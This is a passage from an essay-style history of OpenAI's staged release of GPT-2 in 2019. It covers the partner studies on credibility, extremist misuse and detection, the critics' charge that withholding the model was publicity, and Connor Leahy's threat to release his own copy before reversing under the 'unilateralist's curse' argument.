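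Dr. Amoral would have learned from the paper that scaling up an existing design tenfold brought large gains and that the gains had not run out. Bostrom had worried that publishing algorithms and ideas shortens the leader's lead, and OpenAI published most of the ideas behind GPT-2 on the first day. OpenAI also wrote that nobody could control research of this kind "without slowing down the progress of AI as a whole". It apparently meant this as a reason not to try, though a critic who feared a race might have seen the slowdown as a benefit.

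### May: a model that others could already build

When OpenAI released the second model in May, it had few research results to rely on. Its main justification was that the model, though riskier than the smallest one, was much less risky than the full GPT-2, and that many others could already train something as capable. It also listed factors such as how easily each model produced coherent text, how soon others might publish their own, and how much demand there was for good uses. But it did not say how it weighed them or what result would have made it wait.

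At the same time, OpenAI began sharing the two larger models with selected researchers, and it eventually had four partners. Cornell University studied whether people believed the models' text, and the Middlebury Institute of International Studies looked at how extremists might use the models. The University of Oregon worked on bias, and the University of Texas at Austin worked on detecting generated text.

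The standard agreement, as Solaiman and colleagues summarised it, allowed only approved, non-commercial research. Partners had to report to OpenAI every four weeks and show it any manuscript 30 days before submitting it to a publisher. They also needed OpenAI's written approval to publish, though OpenAI could refuse only on safety grounds. OpenAI chose who studied the withheld models and could block their papers, and the researchers from Cornell and Middlebury became co-authors of its report. Some of their findings were unwelcome, which is reassuring, but outsiders who doubted the results could not run the full model themselves until November.

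### August: convincing text, little visible misuse

Two of the main findings OpenAI published with the third model in August were reasons for caution. In the first Cornell survey, Sarah Kreps and Miles McCain had GPT-2 continue a real New York Times article, and a person picked the best continuations. In one group, 72 per cent of readers judged the generated articles credible, compared with 83 per cent for real Times articles. OpenAI said results like this made it generally more cautious about releasing language models.

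The other worrying finding was that nobody could detect generated text reliably enough. OpenAI thought a detector in everyday use would have to be right 99.9 to 99.99 per cent of the time, but existing methods reached only the low to mid 90s. Those few percentage points greatly change the number of people's posts that are wrongly flagged. If 100 of every 10,000 posts on a website come from a machine, a detector that is right 95 per cent of the time about both kinds of post flags 95 machine posts and 495 human ones, so about five out of six flagged posts were written by people. At 99.9 per cent, it would flag roughly 100 machine posts and 10 human ones.

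OpenAI released the model anyway, mainly because it had seen many good uses of the smaller ones and little misuse. Solaiman and colleagues divided possible attackers into people with little skill, people who could program moderately well, and well-resourced groups such as those working for states. They watched websites and anonymous forums known for spreading disinformation or organising hate movements. They found some people discussing misuse but no direct misuse, and the discussion had declined by mid-May. The people discussing it seemed to understand little about machine learning. Solaiman and colleagues thought media attention to the original announcement had prompted the discussion, so OpenAI's warning may have made some of these people curious.

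Meanwhile, programmers and writers were using the smaller models. Deep TabNine, a tool by a former OpenAI intern, completed lines of code, and the grammar-checking company Grammarly published research on using GPT-2 to correct mistakes. Others used it for poetry, games and chatbots.

The monitoring was a sensible precaution, but it could not support a strong conclusion. OpenAI admitted that the most capable attackers were the hardest to observe, and it knew that several governments had experimented with GPT-2. Only the two smallest models had been public, so the lack of misuse was weaker evidence about the larger ones.

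### November: a small step up in credibility

For the last release, OpenAI had a better study of what the full model would add. Kreps and McCain wanted to imitate someone producing fake news in bulk, so this time nobody picked out the best samples. OpenAI generated 300 stories with each of the three larger models, all from the first sentence of a Times report about the seizure of a North Korean cargo ship. A program removed advertisements and other stray text. Kreps and McCain then recruited 200 people per model through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. Each person read one story and rated how believable, accurate and clear it was, and Kreps and McCain combined the three ratings into a credibility score from 1 to 10.

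The model with 355 million parameters scored 6.07 on average, the one with 774 million scored 6.72, and the full GPT-2 scored 6.91. Only the first increase was statistically significant. Some readers suspected fake news, but none wrote in their comments that they doubted a human had written the story. Many explained away mistakes because the story seemed plausible. Others were less forgiving, including one whose story mentioned two long nuclear wars between the United States and North Korea.

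OpenAI cited these scores as a reason to release the full model, since people found it only slightly more credible than the one already available. In the whole process, this is the clearest case of a measurement supporting a release, but it was one survey with one prompt. Kreps and McCain expected the second gap would also have been significant with more respondents. They also found that the full model's best stories did better than the smaller model's best, which matters if a propagandist can choose which stories to use.

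A more general problem is that comparing each model only to the last one released can hide a large total increase. The full GPT-2 was 0.19 points above its predecessor but 0.84 above the model from May. A laboratory could release a series of models, each only slightly more dangerous than the one before, and end up publishing one it would never have released in a single step. OpenAI's method guards against this only if OpenAI also sets a limit on total risk in advance, and it named none.

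The other studies gave OpenAI less reason to proceed. At Middlebury, Alex Newhouse, Jason Blazakis and Kris McGuffie made four versions of GPT-2 by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on a smaller body of text. They used white supremacist, jihadist, anarchist and Marxist-Leninist writings, including mass shooters' manifestos, speeches by the leader of Islamic State and Mao's Little Red Book. They prompted each version with "The greatest danger facing the world today is", then used the last sentence of each result as the next prompt.

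The researchers then looked at which words were distinctive of each version's output and whether a program could sort the texts by topic. The versions mostly kept to the vocabulary and arguments of their sources, but the white supremacist version produced several lines attacking Christianity, apparently because one of the manifestos had presented such arguments to refute them. The study shows that extremists could produce propaganda in bulk this way. It doesn't show that the propaganda would persuade anyone, because the researchers had not yet tested the texts on readers.

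Generated text remained difficult to detect. In OpenAI's tests, people had written half of the texts, so guessing would be right 50 per cent of the time. The simple detector from May classified 88 per cent of texts correctly when the smallest model had generated the other half, but only 74 per cent when the full model had. When the models chose only among the forty most likely words, accuracy rose to 97 per cent for the smallest model and 93 per cent for the full one. In another test, accuracy fell to 76 per cent after OpenAI had fine-tuned the generating model on Amazon reviews.

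The new detector, which OpenAI built on a language model called RoBERTa, was right about 95 per cent of the time on text from the full GPT-2. OpenAI considered this too low for websites to rely on the detector alone, and thought they would also need human judgment and signs such as how quickly an account posts. OpenAI published the detector and the full model partly to help researchers improve detection, though it recognised that attackers could use the detector to practise evading it.

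In November, OpenAI reported no strong evidence of misuse. People had discussed using GPT-2 for spam and phishing, but OpenAI had found no code or instructions for either. Solaiman and colleagues thought low-skilled attackers were a less immediate threat than they had believed in February.

Withholding the model had also become less useful. Other groups had replicated GPT-2, and some had published larger language models since August. Solaiman and colleagues acknowledged that secrecy could no longer work, because OpenAI had already described the system and anyone determined enough could rebuild it. OpenAI said it had kept to its schedule even after others released larger models so that researchers would have an example of a complete staged release. By the end, the experiment in publication norms justified the delay more than the danger of GPT-2 did.

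The staged release showed how little laboratories knew about each other's work. Before announcing GPT-2, OpenAI did not know whether or how soon others would publish similar models, and afterwards it was largely unable to find out how far attempts to replicate GPT-2 had got. Solaiman and colleagues recommended that laboratories talk to each other more before they publish. They also found it hard to weigh harms against benefits before a release, and called for a principled way of doing so. Neither the Charter nor nine months of practice with GPT-2 had provided one.

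## The charge that withholding GPT-2 was publicity

The day after OpenAI announced GPT-2, academics who worked on language were largely hostile, according to Jeremy Howard, a founder of fast.ai, which teaches machine learning to the public. They said that the model was nothing special and that OpenAI could only be withholding it to generate hype (Howard, 2019, *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2*).

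Critics soon added that OpenAI had shut out researchers with little money, that its caution was futile because others would rebuild the model, and that it had broken the promise of openness in its name. All three accusations could be true even if OpenAI sincerely believed the model was dangerous.

### Journalists first

There was good evidence for the complaint about headlines. OpenAI gave a few journalists access to the full model before it announced GPT-2, and the EFF (the Electronic Frontier Foundation, an online civil liberties group) objected to this later that month. The Guardian told its readers to brace for the robot apocalypse, and Wired called the model too dangerous to make public. In a tweet that The Next Web reproduced, the language researcher Matt Gardner pointed out that OpenAI had also set an embargo, so that every story appeared on the same day, and that no researcher he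 knew of had seen the large model. He concluded that OpenAI "intentionally blew it up".

A commentary on Zeus News, apparently by the machine-learning researcher Zachary Lipton, asked whether OpenAI was right to withhold the model and why this was news at all. Nearly every news site ran the story within days, mostly by paraphrasing the first few articles. OpenAI had prompted the coverage but did not write the headlines, and its own announcement was more hesitant than they were. Two of its researchers, Amanda Askell and Miles Brundage, told VentureBeat that the reason for caution was that they were not highly confident people would use the model for more good than harm. Jack Clark, OpenAI's policy director, wrote on Twitter that part of the idea was to have this conversation and find better approaches, including to the question of who should assess such risks.

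The EFF replied, in effect, that OpenAI had made that conversation difficult. OpenAI had published a list of possible harms without rigorously assessing any of them, and outsiders could not test the model to see how frightening it was.

Hugh Zhang, a language researcher at Stanford, thought the samples OpenAI chose made GPT-2 look better than it was. In The Gradient's *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model* (2019), he noted that the unicorns in one story had a single horn in one sentence and four in the next. An absurd opening also hides mistakes, because nonsense fits in with it. He judged that a malicious person could not directly use any of the samples. But he had looked at the wrong page of unselected samples. After Alec Radford, the lead author of the GPT-2 paper, pointed this out, Zhang added a correction admitting that the unselected samples were much closer to the chosen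 ones than he had thought. KDnuggets' *OpenAI’s GPT-2* (2019) defended OpenAI on this point, noting that it had stated how many attempts each chosen sample took. The writer said that few papers do this, including the writer's own.

Howard agreed with the academics that GPT-2 contained no important new algorithm. But every layperson he had spoken to was amazed by it, and he thought people outside the field were right to care more about a technology's effects than its technical novelty. He added that the hardest step in developing a technology is often showing that something can be done at all. If so, OpenAI had already done that step for others by announcing GPT-2, whether or not it released the weights.

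### Who could study the model

Anima Anandkumar, director of machine-learning research at Nvidia, called OpenAI's approach counterproductive. According to VentureBeat, she argued that it hurt students and academics in marginalised communities, who have the fewest resources, and did little to stop malicious groups from replicating the model. Soon after the announcement, she and OpenAI's Askell took part in a live panel for the TWIML podcast, *Dissecting the Controversy around OpenAI's New Language Model*.

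Howard's estimate of the cost shows how both halves of Anandkumar's complaint could be true. OpenAI had trained the first GPT in a month on eight graphics processors, and GPT-2 had about ten times as many parameters, so he assumed it would need eighty processors for a month. Renting ten servers at about $5,300 each comes to roughly $50,000, and he doubled this to allow for mistakes. Most students can't spend $100,000 on an experiment, but a government that wants to influence a foreign election can, and Howard expected the most serious misuse to come from that kind of attacker.

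Zhang and the EFF were more concerned about the example OpenAI was setting. Zhang trusted OpenAI's results because it had a record of open work, but he expected that less honest laboratories would also ask people to take their claims on trust. The EFF argued that private companies already have commercial reasons to hide their data and code, and that the custom of publishing encourages them to share. Without that custom, it argued, AI research might come to resemble an arms race between corporate giants. Bostrom had also feared a race, but he expected openness to narrow the gap between competitors.

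OpenAI's answer was the partnership programme, which began in May after Askell and Brundage told VentureBeat that OpenAI was considering it. The law professor Rebecca Crootof approved of the programme in *Artificial Intelligence Research Needs Responsible Publication Norms* (2019). Closed publication usually favours large institutions over small ones, but she thought that sharing the model with trusted outsiders reduced this problem.

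The programme reached very few people, however, and its limits gave some researchers a reason to build the models OpenAI was trying to delay. For *The Artefacts of Intelligence*, a doctoral dissertation on how AI researchers share their work, Shevlane interviewed Rowan Zellers of the University of Washington, whose group had sought access. Zellers said OpenAI offered remote use of one of the smaller withheld models, without its weights or control over its word selection. His group wanted to study methods of word selection that are harder to detect, so it built its own model, Grover, which specialised in fake news. Two students at Brown University also decided to copy GPT-2 after failing to get access.

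### Whether withholding could work

An assistant professor at New York University told reporters that one person with enough computing power could reproduce GPT-2 in a month or two. It took six months for anyone to publish a comparable model. The two Brown students, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, did so in August 2019, and the software company Salesforce released a slightly larger model, CTRL, in September. Gokaslan and Cohen used $500,000 worth of free computing from Google, though Gokaslan said most of it was wasted. He thought a patient person could do it for less than $10,000.

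Shevlane calculated that OpenAI had kept malicious actors from getting a model like the full GPT-2 for about four to seven months, and called this a partial success. The delay lasted that long partly because others cooperated. The start-up Hugging Face and the Israeli company AI21 Labs both waited for OpenAI before releasing larger models of their own, although AI21 Labs thought people were exaggerating the risk of fake news. Connor Leahy, a student in Germany who believed he had rebuilt the full model, also decided not to publish it.

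Richard Socher, the chief scientist at Salesforce, at first criticised OpenAI by arguing that such models were not dangerous. When Salesforce released CTRL, he and two colleagues argued more generally, in *Pretrained AI Models* (Varshney, Keskar and Socher 2019), that self-regulation by a model's producers is inadequate, partly because scientists caught up in their own work can't be expected to restrain themselves. Shevlane considered this arguably circular, since Salesforce's researchers used their own lack of restraint to justify publishing.

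Varshney and his co-authors also argued that a model's effects depend mostly on the people who adapt it later. They estimated that training GPT-2 cost $250,000, whereas adapting BERT, a similar model from Google, to answer questions cost about $3. But these figures also support withholding. If training is expensive and adaptation is cheap, the laboratory that pays for the training has the best chance of controlling what happens next, and it loses that chance by publishing the weights. A member of OpenAI's policy team made this argument to Shevlane.

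Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, advised researchers to disregard the excuse that somebody else will soon publish the same thing, and to ask what decision they would want the whole field to make. If every laboratory used that excuse, they would all publish something that none of them thought safe. The advice works best when the field is small, and it can't do much about a rival who doesn't care what the field decides.

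### "ClosedAI"

Crootof reported that some commentators thought OpenAI had betrayed its mission and should rename itself "ClosedAI". Zhang wrote that OpenAI had ended its love affair with open source. OpenAI had abandoned the promise of access that Musk and Altman made in 2015, but its decision to withhold GPT-2 was consistent with the Charter.

AI-risk critics had seen that earlier promise as the problem. Zhang, the EFF, Anandkumar and Socher all based their criticism on the benefits of open research, and their proposed remedies would not have reassured Alexander. The EFF wanted OpenAI to give academics the full model, and Zhang wanted it to commit to publishing by a specific date in the near future. The EFF also asked for public education about AI in place of "existential fear-mongering about vague threats". The anger of these openness advocates shows that OpenAI had offended a large part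 of its own profession, but it isn't evidence that AI-risk critics considered the decision empty.

The openness advocates did not reject all secrecy either. Zhang accepted that nobody should publish instructions for making resistant bacteria, and allowed a short delay for especially dangerous tools of deception. The EFF left open whether OpenAI had been right to withhold GPT-2 and focused on how it had done so. *The Gradient* also published a full reply to Zhang, *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model*, which argued that access to AI is not good in itself.

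### The comparison with software flaws

People on both sides compared GPT-2 to a software flaw. A security researcher who finds a flaw usually tells the program's maker first, allows time for a repair, and then publishes the details so that everyone can protect themselves. OpenAI described its decision as an experiment in this practice, which security experts call responsible disclosure. Howard likened a sudden release of GPT-2 to a zero-day attack, which exploits a flaw before anyone has prepared for it, and he did not want to make such surprises normal in AI.

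Others used the same comparison to argue for publishing. Gokaslan told Shevlane and Dafoe that security researchers often wait only about a month before publishing, far less than OpenAI did. By September Socher had accepted that text generators carry dangers but now argued that researchers needed access to them to guard against misuse. Zellers told Shevlane that withholding such models was the biggest danger, because defenders would be unprepared when attackers built better ones.

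The EFF thought the comparison was useless. No company can issue a patch for fake news, and in February OpenAI had set no date for a full release. It concluded that waiting would only make things worse, as powerful institutions rebuilt the model while the public remained ignorant. But the lack of a patch also weakens the case for publishing, because defenders benefit from knowing about a flaw only if they can do something about it.

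Shevlane and Dafoe, who both worked at Oxford, tried to work out when publication helps defenders more than attackers. On the attackers' side, they asked whether people who might misuse a discovery could have made it themselves, and whether they could apply it once published. Publication makes the most difference to people who are skilled enough to use the work but could not have produced it. On the defenders' side, they asked whether defenders already know about the danger, whether an effective defence exists, and how easily it can be spread.

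Software does well on this test because programmers can often write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and automatic updates carry it to users. Attackers also have a good chance of finding the flaw on their own. Locks do much worse. In 2003 a researcher showed how to work out a building's master key from an ordinary one, and the only complete remedy was to replace the whole lock system. Nuclear weapons do worse still, because the design of a uranium-enrichment machine doesn't help anyone build a better bunker.

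An example with invented numbers shows how much the patch matters. Suppose ten attackers know about a flaw in a million computers, and publication raises their number to a hundred. If a patch then protects 99 per cent of the computers, the number of possible attacker-victim pairs falls from 10 million to 1 million. If the weakness is instead in a million readers, and a public warning protects only 20 per cent of them, the number of pairs rises to 80 million.

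Shevlane and Dafoe thought AI misuse would often resemble the second case. AI systems can imitate what people do, so misusing them can exploit habits that society relies on. In one fraud, criminals used artificial speech to imitate a chief executive's voice on the telephone. The victim relied on the voice to identify the caller, which is sensible nearly all the time. Readers similarly assume that a person wrote a fluent article, and that habit can't be changed as quickly as software can be updated.

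Zhang believed that society could adapt to text generators if people knew what they could do, and therefore wanted to make their power as widely known as possible. Stalin had his enemies removed from photographs when most people did not know that this could be done. Photoshop later made such editing easy, but Zhang argued that it did little damage because everyone learned about it. Shevlane and Dafoe replied to this kind of argument that constant suspicion is a burden and can lead people to distrust true information too. Readers who know that machines can write news also still have to decide which articles machines wrote. Yet OpenAI was itself relying partly on public suspicion. Solaiman and colleagues hoped that the nine-month delay would give people time to become a little more mistrustful of everything they read.

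Detection programs might do some of this work for readers. Zellers's group found that Grover was good at recognising its own fake news, and this became a popular argument for releasing such models. But attackers can run the detector too and publish only the articles it misses. Shevlane and Dafoe noted that in the group's tests, those articles were harder to catch unless the detector could train on many of them. Detecting a faked voice on the telephone might also require somebody to monitor ordinary calls.

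Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publishing would make misuse worse in a significant fraction of AI cases, and more often than in computer security. They argued carefully by comparison but did not count actual attacks. They also left out the economic and scientific benefits of openness, which might outweigh the harm. They had some ties to OpenAI's side of the debate. They thanked Clark and Brundage for comments and were funded by the Open Philanthropy Project, which had also given OpenAI its large grant.

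Their main analysis covered deliberate misuse, the case of Alexander's Dr. Evil. In an appendix they suggested that it could also apply to careless users, like his Dr. Amoral. In that case the fault lies in the AI itself, and other researchers might fix it after publication. The builders could instead fix it themselves before publishing, if nobody else was about to release the same system unfixed.

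### What machine-learning researchers thought

The loudest reactions to GPT-2 may not have been typical of the field. For *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Baobao Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues (2021) surveyed researchers who had published at either of two leading conferences. They emailed 3,030 people in September and October 2019, shortly before OpenAI released the full model, and 524 (17 per cent) answered at least part of the survey.

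Of these researchers, 59 per cent agreed (20 per cent strongly and 39 per cent somewhat) that research institutions should practise pre-publication review, meaning a serious discussion of the ethics of publishing a piece of work before it appears. Support was higher among those who knew more about AI safety or wanted the field to give it more priority. Of those asked, 84 per cent said researchers must always share a general description of their methods, but only 22 per cent said they must always share the trained model. OpenAI had published its methods and withheld its largest models, so it had broken a requirement that few of these researchers considered absolute. They also trusted OpenAI more than most of the other technology companies listed in the survey.

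These answers make it hard to argue that machine-learning researchers as a group regarded any caution about publishing as a stunt. They don't show approval of what OpenAI did, because the questions on publication did not ask whether it had been right about GPT-2, and somebody who favours review could still think OpenAI's review reached the wrong answer. On average, respondents thought researchers should be encouraged to share their models. Respondents were also more likely to work at universities than people who did not reply.

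Shevlane's interviews help explain why so many people were still angry. He conducted 42 interviews with 37 people between 2019 and 2021, including staff at OpenAI and researchers at universities and other companies. They were not a random sample, since he found many of them by emailing people who had written conference papers. Most of those he emailed never answered, and he suspected that those who did were unusually interested in the subject. The interviews can therefore show how people reasoned but not how common that reasoning was.

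One cause of the anger was competition for credit. Academics already felt that company laboratories got too much of it, and anyone who calls a model dangerous because it can do something new is also claiming a breakthrough. One researcher joked on Twitter that GPT-2 had beaten the previous best score on a standard test by 0.8, so it was dangerous. Others worried that excited news stories would lead to disappointment and then funding cuts.

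Many of the researchers Shevlane spoke to also thought that preventing misuse was not their responsibility. One professor remarked that a person can stab someone in the eye with a pen. A doctoral student at Berkeley was sceptical of any claimed advance until he could test it himself, which is a good scientific reason to want the model. But he laughed at the resulting difficulty that by the time open testing shows people can misuse a model, it is too late to withhold it.

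### Telling publicity from sincerity

Crootof called this the pretext problem. A laboratory can exaggerate a danger to excuse secrecy that serves its own interests. She thought the best protection was for the laboratory to explain what its system can do and why it is withholding the system, so that others can judge whether the reasons are credible. OpenAI did some of this, though the EFF was right that it gave little analysis in February.

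OpenAI also had a reason to want attention. It was raising money in 2019, and in March, a month after the announcement, it said it was setting up a company that could make a limited profit. This makes the suspicion reasonable, but the timing alone does not show that investors were the audience. In November, OpenAI gave the whole model away. That is evidence against a different suspicion, that it wanted to keep GPT-2 as valuable property, but has no bearing on whether it had wanted headlines in February.

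Private statements by OpenAI's staff from before the announcement would be better evidence. A senior employee whom Shevlane calls Cameron recalled people at OpenAI worrying about "deep fakes for text" during 2018, and people telling him not to release the model before the American elections that November. Around the turn of the year he used the model to generate false stories about Theresa May and Brexit, and the samples he posted alarmed his colleagues. If this is accurate, the fear was real and came before the publicity. But Cameron was describing his own organization's motives in hindsight, and Shevlane had only limited access to OpenAI's internal decisions.

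Cameron was equally frank about wanting attention. He said withholding GPT-2 was important because of possible misuse and was also "a symbolic thing". In January 2019, Google researchers had published a post about a related system that listed generating long, realistic articles among its exciting uses. Cameron and his colleagues expected other laboratories to start discussing the technology soon, and he recalled thinking, "We should try and frame this." They wanted to change publication norms before more powerful models arrived and knew other researchers would dislike it.

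So the decision was partly a publicity move, meant, on this account, to make people take a danger seriously. Seeking publicity is compatible with giving a warning, because a public warning has to attract attention to work. On Zhang's own theory that public awareness is the best defence against tools of deception, the headlines probably did more good than a quiet release of the code would have. The headlines also affected other companies. Nvidia trained a much larger model in 2019 and kept the weights private, which Cameron attributed to fear of bad press.

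Those who undercut OpenAI had their own interests. Google's cloud-computing team supplied free computing for the copies of GPT-2, and Gokaslan believed it wanted papers that would show off its specialised chips. He said the team asked the Brown students to release their model quietly. Salesforce wrote that its decision to publish CTRL drew on the values of people from across society, but it had consulted only a few staff at the Partnership on AI, a non-profit with many member organisations. They gave Salesforce a list of questions and did not recommend a release. Salesforce kept its answers confidential.

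It is harder to excuse OpenAI for letting journalists try the model before independent experts had examined it. OpenAI may have kept the full model from the public because it feared misuse, and briefed the press because it wanted to start a debate, but neither reason required giving journalists access first.

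## Why some AI-risk researchers defended the decision as a precedent

People who worked on AI policy took the news about GPT-2 much better than academics who worked on language. In a review of 2019, CSET, a Georgetown University research centre that studies technology and security, described the reactions in policy circles as largely positive. People in those circles appreciated the attempt to develop publication norms, "even if this particular work was not especially risky". Those who thought the model fairly safe but still approved of withholding it usually did so because it set an example for later models.

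Ryan Lowe, a researcher at McGill University, defended OpenAI in a piece that KDnuggets published. He expected that people would sooner or later be able to do harm with machine-learning research, and he doubted that researchers should wait until then to decide how to handle it.

OpenAI was also following up a question its own staff had helped raise. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, the report Clark had cited to Congress, asked whether researchers should sometimes delay or withhold a result for security reasons, but left the question open. In *Artefacts of Intelligence*, Shevlane quotes a co-author of the report who worked at OpenAI as saying that "talk is cheap" and that acting on publication norms is harder than recommending them.

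Rohin Shah, who wrote the Alignment Newsletter, the weekly digest that had praised the Charter, was more reserved. He noted that withholding the model was unusual for research but "in accordance with its charter", and left the debate to others because he had not followed it closely enough. He wrote much more about the model itself. He was surprised that ten times more data and parameters had produced such a large improvement, and took this as strong support for the idea that enough computing power and varied data could lead to generally capable AI. Alexander also wrote about GPT-2 as a step towards general intelligence.

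Shah traced the decision only to the Charter, and neither Shah nor CSET presented it as an answer to Alexander's and Bostrom's warnings about openness. A fuller defence, much closer to those warnings, came four months later, when a student threatened to release a copy of GPT-2 himself.

### A student's ultimatum

Connor Leahy was a computer science undergraduate at the Technical University of Munich who had taught himself machine learning. He built his copy of GPT-2 mostly in April and May 2019, in a university computer lab. In *Replicating GPT2–1.5B* (2019), he estimated that the work took about 200 hours and that he spent €600 to €800 of his own money on collecting data, testing the code and running experiments.

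The main computing power was worth far more, about $43,000 by his estimate, but Google provided it free. He had joined a Google programme that lends machines to researchers, found them too small for the full model and basically given up. When the programme's staff asked him for feedback, he told them what he was trying to do and what he would need, and they offered him a much larger system. He told Shevlane that the offer astonished him.

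Leahy said the code OpenAI had already published was "basically 80% of what you need". He had never used that type of model or Google's specialised chips, and he thought most people who had studied AI as undergraduates could have done the same with the same machines.

He had admired OpenAI, but assumed it was now hoarding information out of corporate greed. The secrecy also attracted him. He called himself a curious hacker, and thought OpenAI had turned GPT-2 into a myth, which made copying it much cooler.

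On 6 June Leahy announced that he would release his copy on 1 July unless someone gave him a convincing reason not to. In a separate essay of about 11,000 words, he explained his reasons, including the hope that such models would push society to deal better with misinformation, and asked readers to argue with him. The threat was credible because he had already published a model slightly larger than the one OpenAI released in May.

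Leahy's announcement spread beyond AI researchers to cryptocurrency enthusiasts and a Spanish pregnancy website, which disapproved. He thought most people who replied wanted him to release the model. Rowan Zellers, whose group had built Grover, shared the post and argued that OpenAI's strategy looked bad if even an undergraduate could copy GPT-2.

Leahy had also emailed OpenAI, and by the next day he was on a video call with Clark and two of the model's creators, Alec Radford and Jeff Wu. Clark explained the possible misuses in more detail than OpenAI had in public, and described Russia's disinformation campaign on social media during its annexation of Crimea. Leahy found all three friendly and took the dangers more seriously afterwards, but he still leaned towards releasing the model.

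Buck Shlegeris, a researcher at MIRI, conceded to Shevlane that releasing the model would probably do little direct harm. The harm from easier "babbling text" seemed small to him compared with the risks from far more powerful future systems. He worried that laboratories would rush to use those systems before making them safe, and he saw the staged release as an early attempt to make caution normal.

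Leahy changed his mind immediately. On 13 June he announced in a post called *The Hacker Learns to Trust* that he would keep the model private. He still stood by most of what he had written about GPT-2 itself.

### The case for respecting a delay

The argument that changed Leahy's mind runs roughly as follows:

1. At some point, someone will build an AI system that is truly dangerous to release.
2. The builders are more likely to hold it back, and others to let them, if researchers already accept delays for the sake of safety.
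3. Researchers can establish that custom in time only by respecting delays in earlier cases, including those where the danger is small or doubtful.
4. Publishing a copy of GPT-2 while OpenAI was still studying the model would teach laboratories that a delay brings ridicule and a rival release.
5. So researchers should respect OpenAI's delay even if GPT-2 is harmless.

Clark had tried to persuade Leahy that GPT-2 was dangerous, but Shlegeris's argument doesn't depend on that. It is also much closer to what AI-risk critics had feared than OpenAI's own reasons were. Shlegeris was thinking of developers who need more time to make a system safe, like the leader in Bostrom's example who needs eight months. Leahy added that a researcher's career or a company's market share can depend on publishing first. If other people respected a delay instead of punishing it, developers would lose less by being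 cautious.

OpenAI did have the motive Shlegeris credited it with. Cameron, the senior employee who wanted to change publication norms early, expected the attempt to seem like "a big joke" at first but to be very important in five years.

The argument, however, overlooks a difference between delaying the release of a finished model and delaying work on a dangerous one. If the leading developer in Bostrom's scenario pauses, its rivals catch up. OpenAI could keep GPT-2's weights private while it built the next model, so it lost some goodwill but no time. Researchers might therefore come to accept unpublished weights without getting any better at slowing development.

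Leahy wanted researchers to respect one another's safety concerns even when those concerns turned out to be wrong, which would worsen the pretext problem Crootof described. It would be safer to extend this respect only to developers who explain what they are checking and when they expect to finish. OpenAI did little of this in February.

### The unilateralist's curse

In early June, Leahy faced a problem that Bostrom and two other Oxford philosophers, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg, had analysed in a 2016 paper and called the unilateralist's curse. When many people can each take a risky step alone, the most optimistic one decides for all of them.

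Suppose that releasing a model would do more harm than good, and that its true value on some scale is −1. Each of n groups estimates the value independently, with errors that follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. A group releases the model if its own estimate is above zero, which happens about 16 per cent of the time. If p is that probability, the chance that at least one group releases the model is

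P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

The chance of at least one mistake is 16 per cent with one group, about 58 per cent with five, and about 82 per cent with ten. It rises even though all the groups mean well and judge equally carefully, because one mistake is enough and each additional group could make it.

Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg therefore recommended more conformity than people might otherwise think sensible. For example, the groups can compare their evidence before any of them acts, or a group that is more optimistic than the rest can defer to them. Leahy compared evidence by publishing his reasons and listening to objections for a week, when he could simply have released the model. One LessWrong writer who summarised the episode was delighted by this and took it as an encouraging sign that AI researchers might avoid the curse.

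Another reader thought Leahy should have written to OpenAI privately and given it time to respond before issuing a public ultimatum. This is a reasonable standard of courtesy, but a private approach would probably have failed here. Talking to OpenAI did not change Leahy's mind, and Shlegeris confirmed that he would not have contacted Leahy if the plan had been private.

The unilateralist's curse fits the episode only in part, because it applies only if the action is harmful. Shlegeris expected little direct harm from releasing GPT-2, so Leahy's first judgment of the model may well have been correct. Leahy mainly avoided damaging a custom that hardly existed yet.

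It is also unclear whom he should have conformed to. Most people who answered him favoured release, so a vote among them would have gone against OpenAI. The curse concerns people who are able to act, and most groups that could build such a model were holding back. But some of them were waiting out of courtesy to OpenAI, not because they shared its fears.

### A weak copy and a question of status

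Leahy's model turned out to be far worse than he had believed. In a short *Addendum* (2019), which he published on the day he announced his change of mind, he compared it with GPT-2 on three standard tests, after OpenAI had helped him with the measurements. The scores are perplexities. For a text of N words, perplexity is

PP = exp( −(1/N) × Σ ln p(sᵢ | s₁, …, sᵢ₋₁) )

This is roughly the number of equally likely words among which the model is choosing at each step, so lower is better.

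| Test | GPT-2 | Leahy's copy |
|---|---|---|
| WikiText-2 (Wikipedia articles) | 18.67 | 43.79 |
| LAMBADA (final words of passages from novels) | 8.63 | 109.47 |
| Penn Treebank (mostly newspaper text) | 36.51 | 202.29 |

Leahy doubted that his copy was as dangerous a text generator as even the smallest GPT-2, which anyone could already download. He had used different training data and a different method of adjusting the parameters, partly because OpenAI had not published every detail. He had also let his training and test data mix, which made his early measurements unreliable. He admitted that he had got cold feet once he realised what he might have, and had acted rashly.

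Leahy believed the faults in his model were easy to fix, and Zellers thought another month and more data might have been enough. Leahy decided not to try for the time being. He still kept the weights private because somebody might save computing power by starting from his model, and because releasing it would undermine what he had just written about norms.

A LessWrong commenter argued that Leahy had given way because important people had treated him with respect, and guessed that he would have released the model out of spite if anonymous strangers had made the same argument with insults. The copy did not work, so withholding it was purely symbolic. It also let him replace an embarrassing failure with an essay about his principles.

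The writer who had praised Leahy accepted that status played some part but denied it was the main motive. An hour with friendly people from a prestigious laboratory had not changed Leahy's decision. He had said he would consider objections from anyone, and had answered many, including rude ones. The writer thought Leahy's original reasons were clear and the argument against them was subtle enough that an honest person could have missed it. The writer conceded having formed this view before learning how weak the copy was.

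The point about OpenAI's call is good but doesn't settle the matter, because Leahy had distrusted OpenAI and admired MIRI, so a MIRI researcher may have had more standing with him than anyone on the call. His motives matter little for the precedent, though, because a symbolic act can set an example if other people take the intended lesson from it. At least one legal scholar did. In Lawfare that October, Crootof reported that Leahy had held back "precisely to help forge responsible release norms".

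The weakness of the copy is a bigger problem for anyone citing the episode as evidence that the norm worked. Leahy decided not to release a model that was of little use to attackers or anyone else. His decision doesn't show what he would have done with a working copy, or what a researcher would do if their next paper depended on publishing one.

### The copy that two students released

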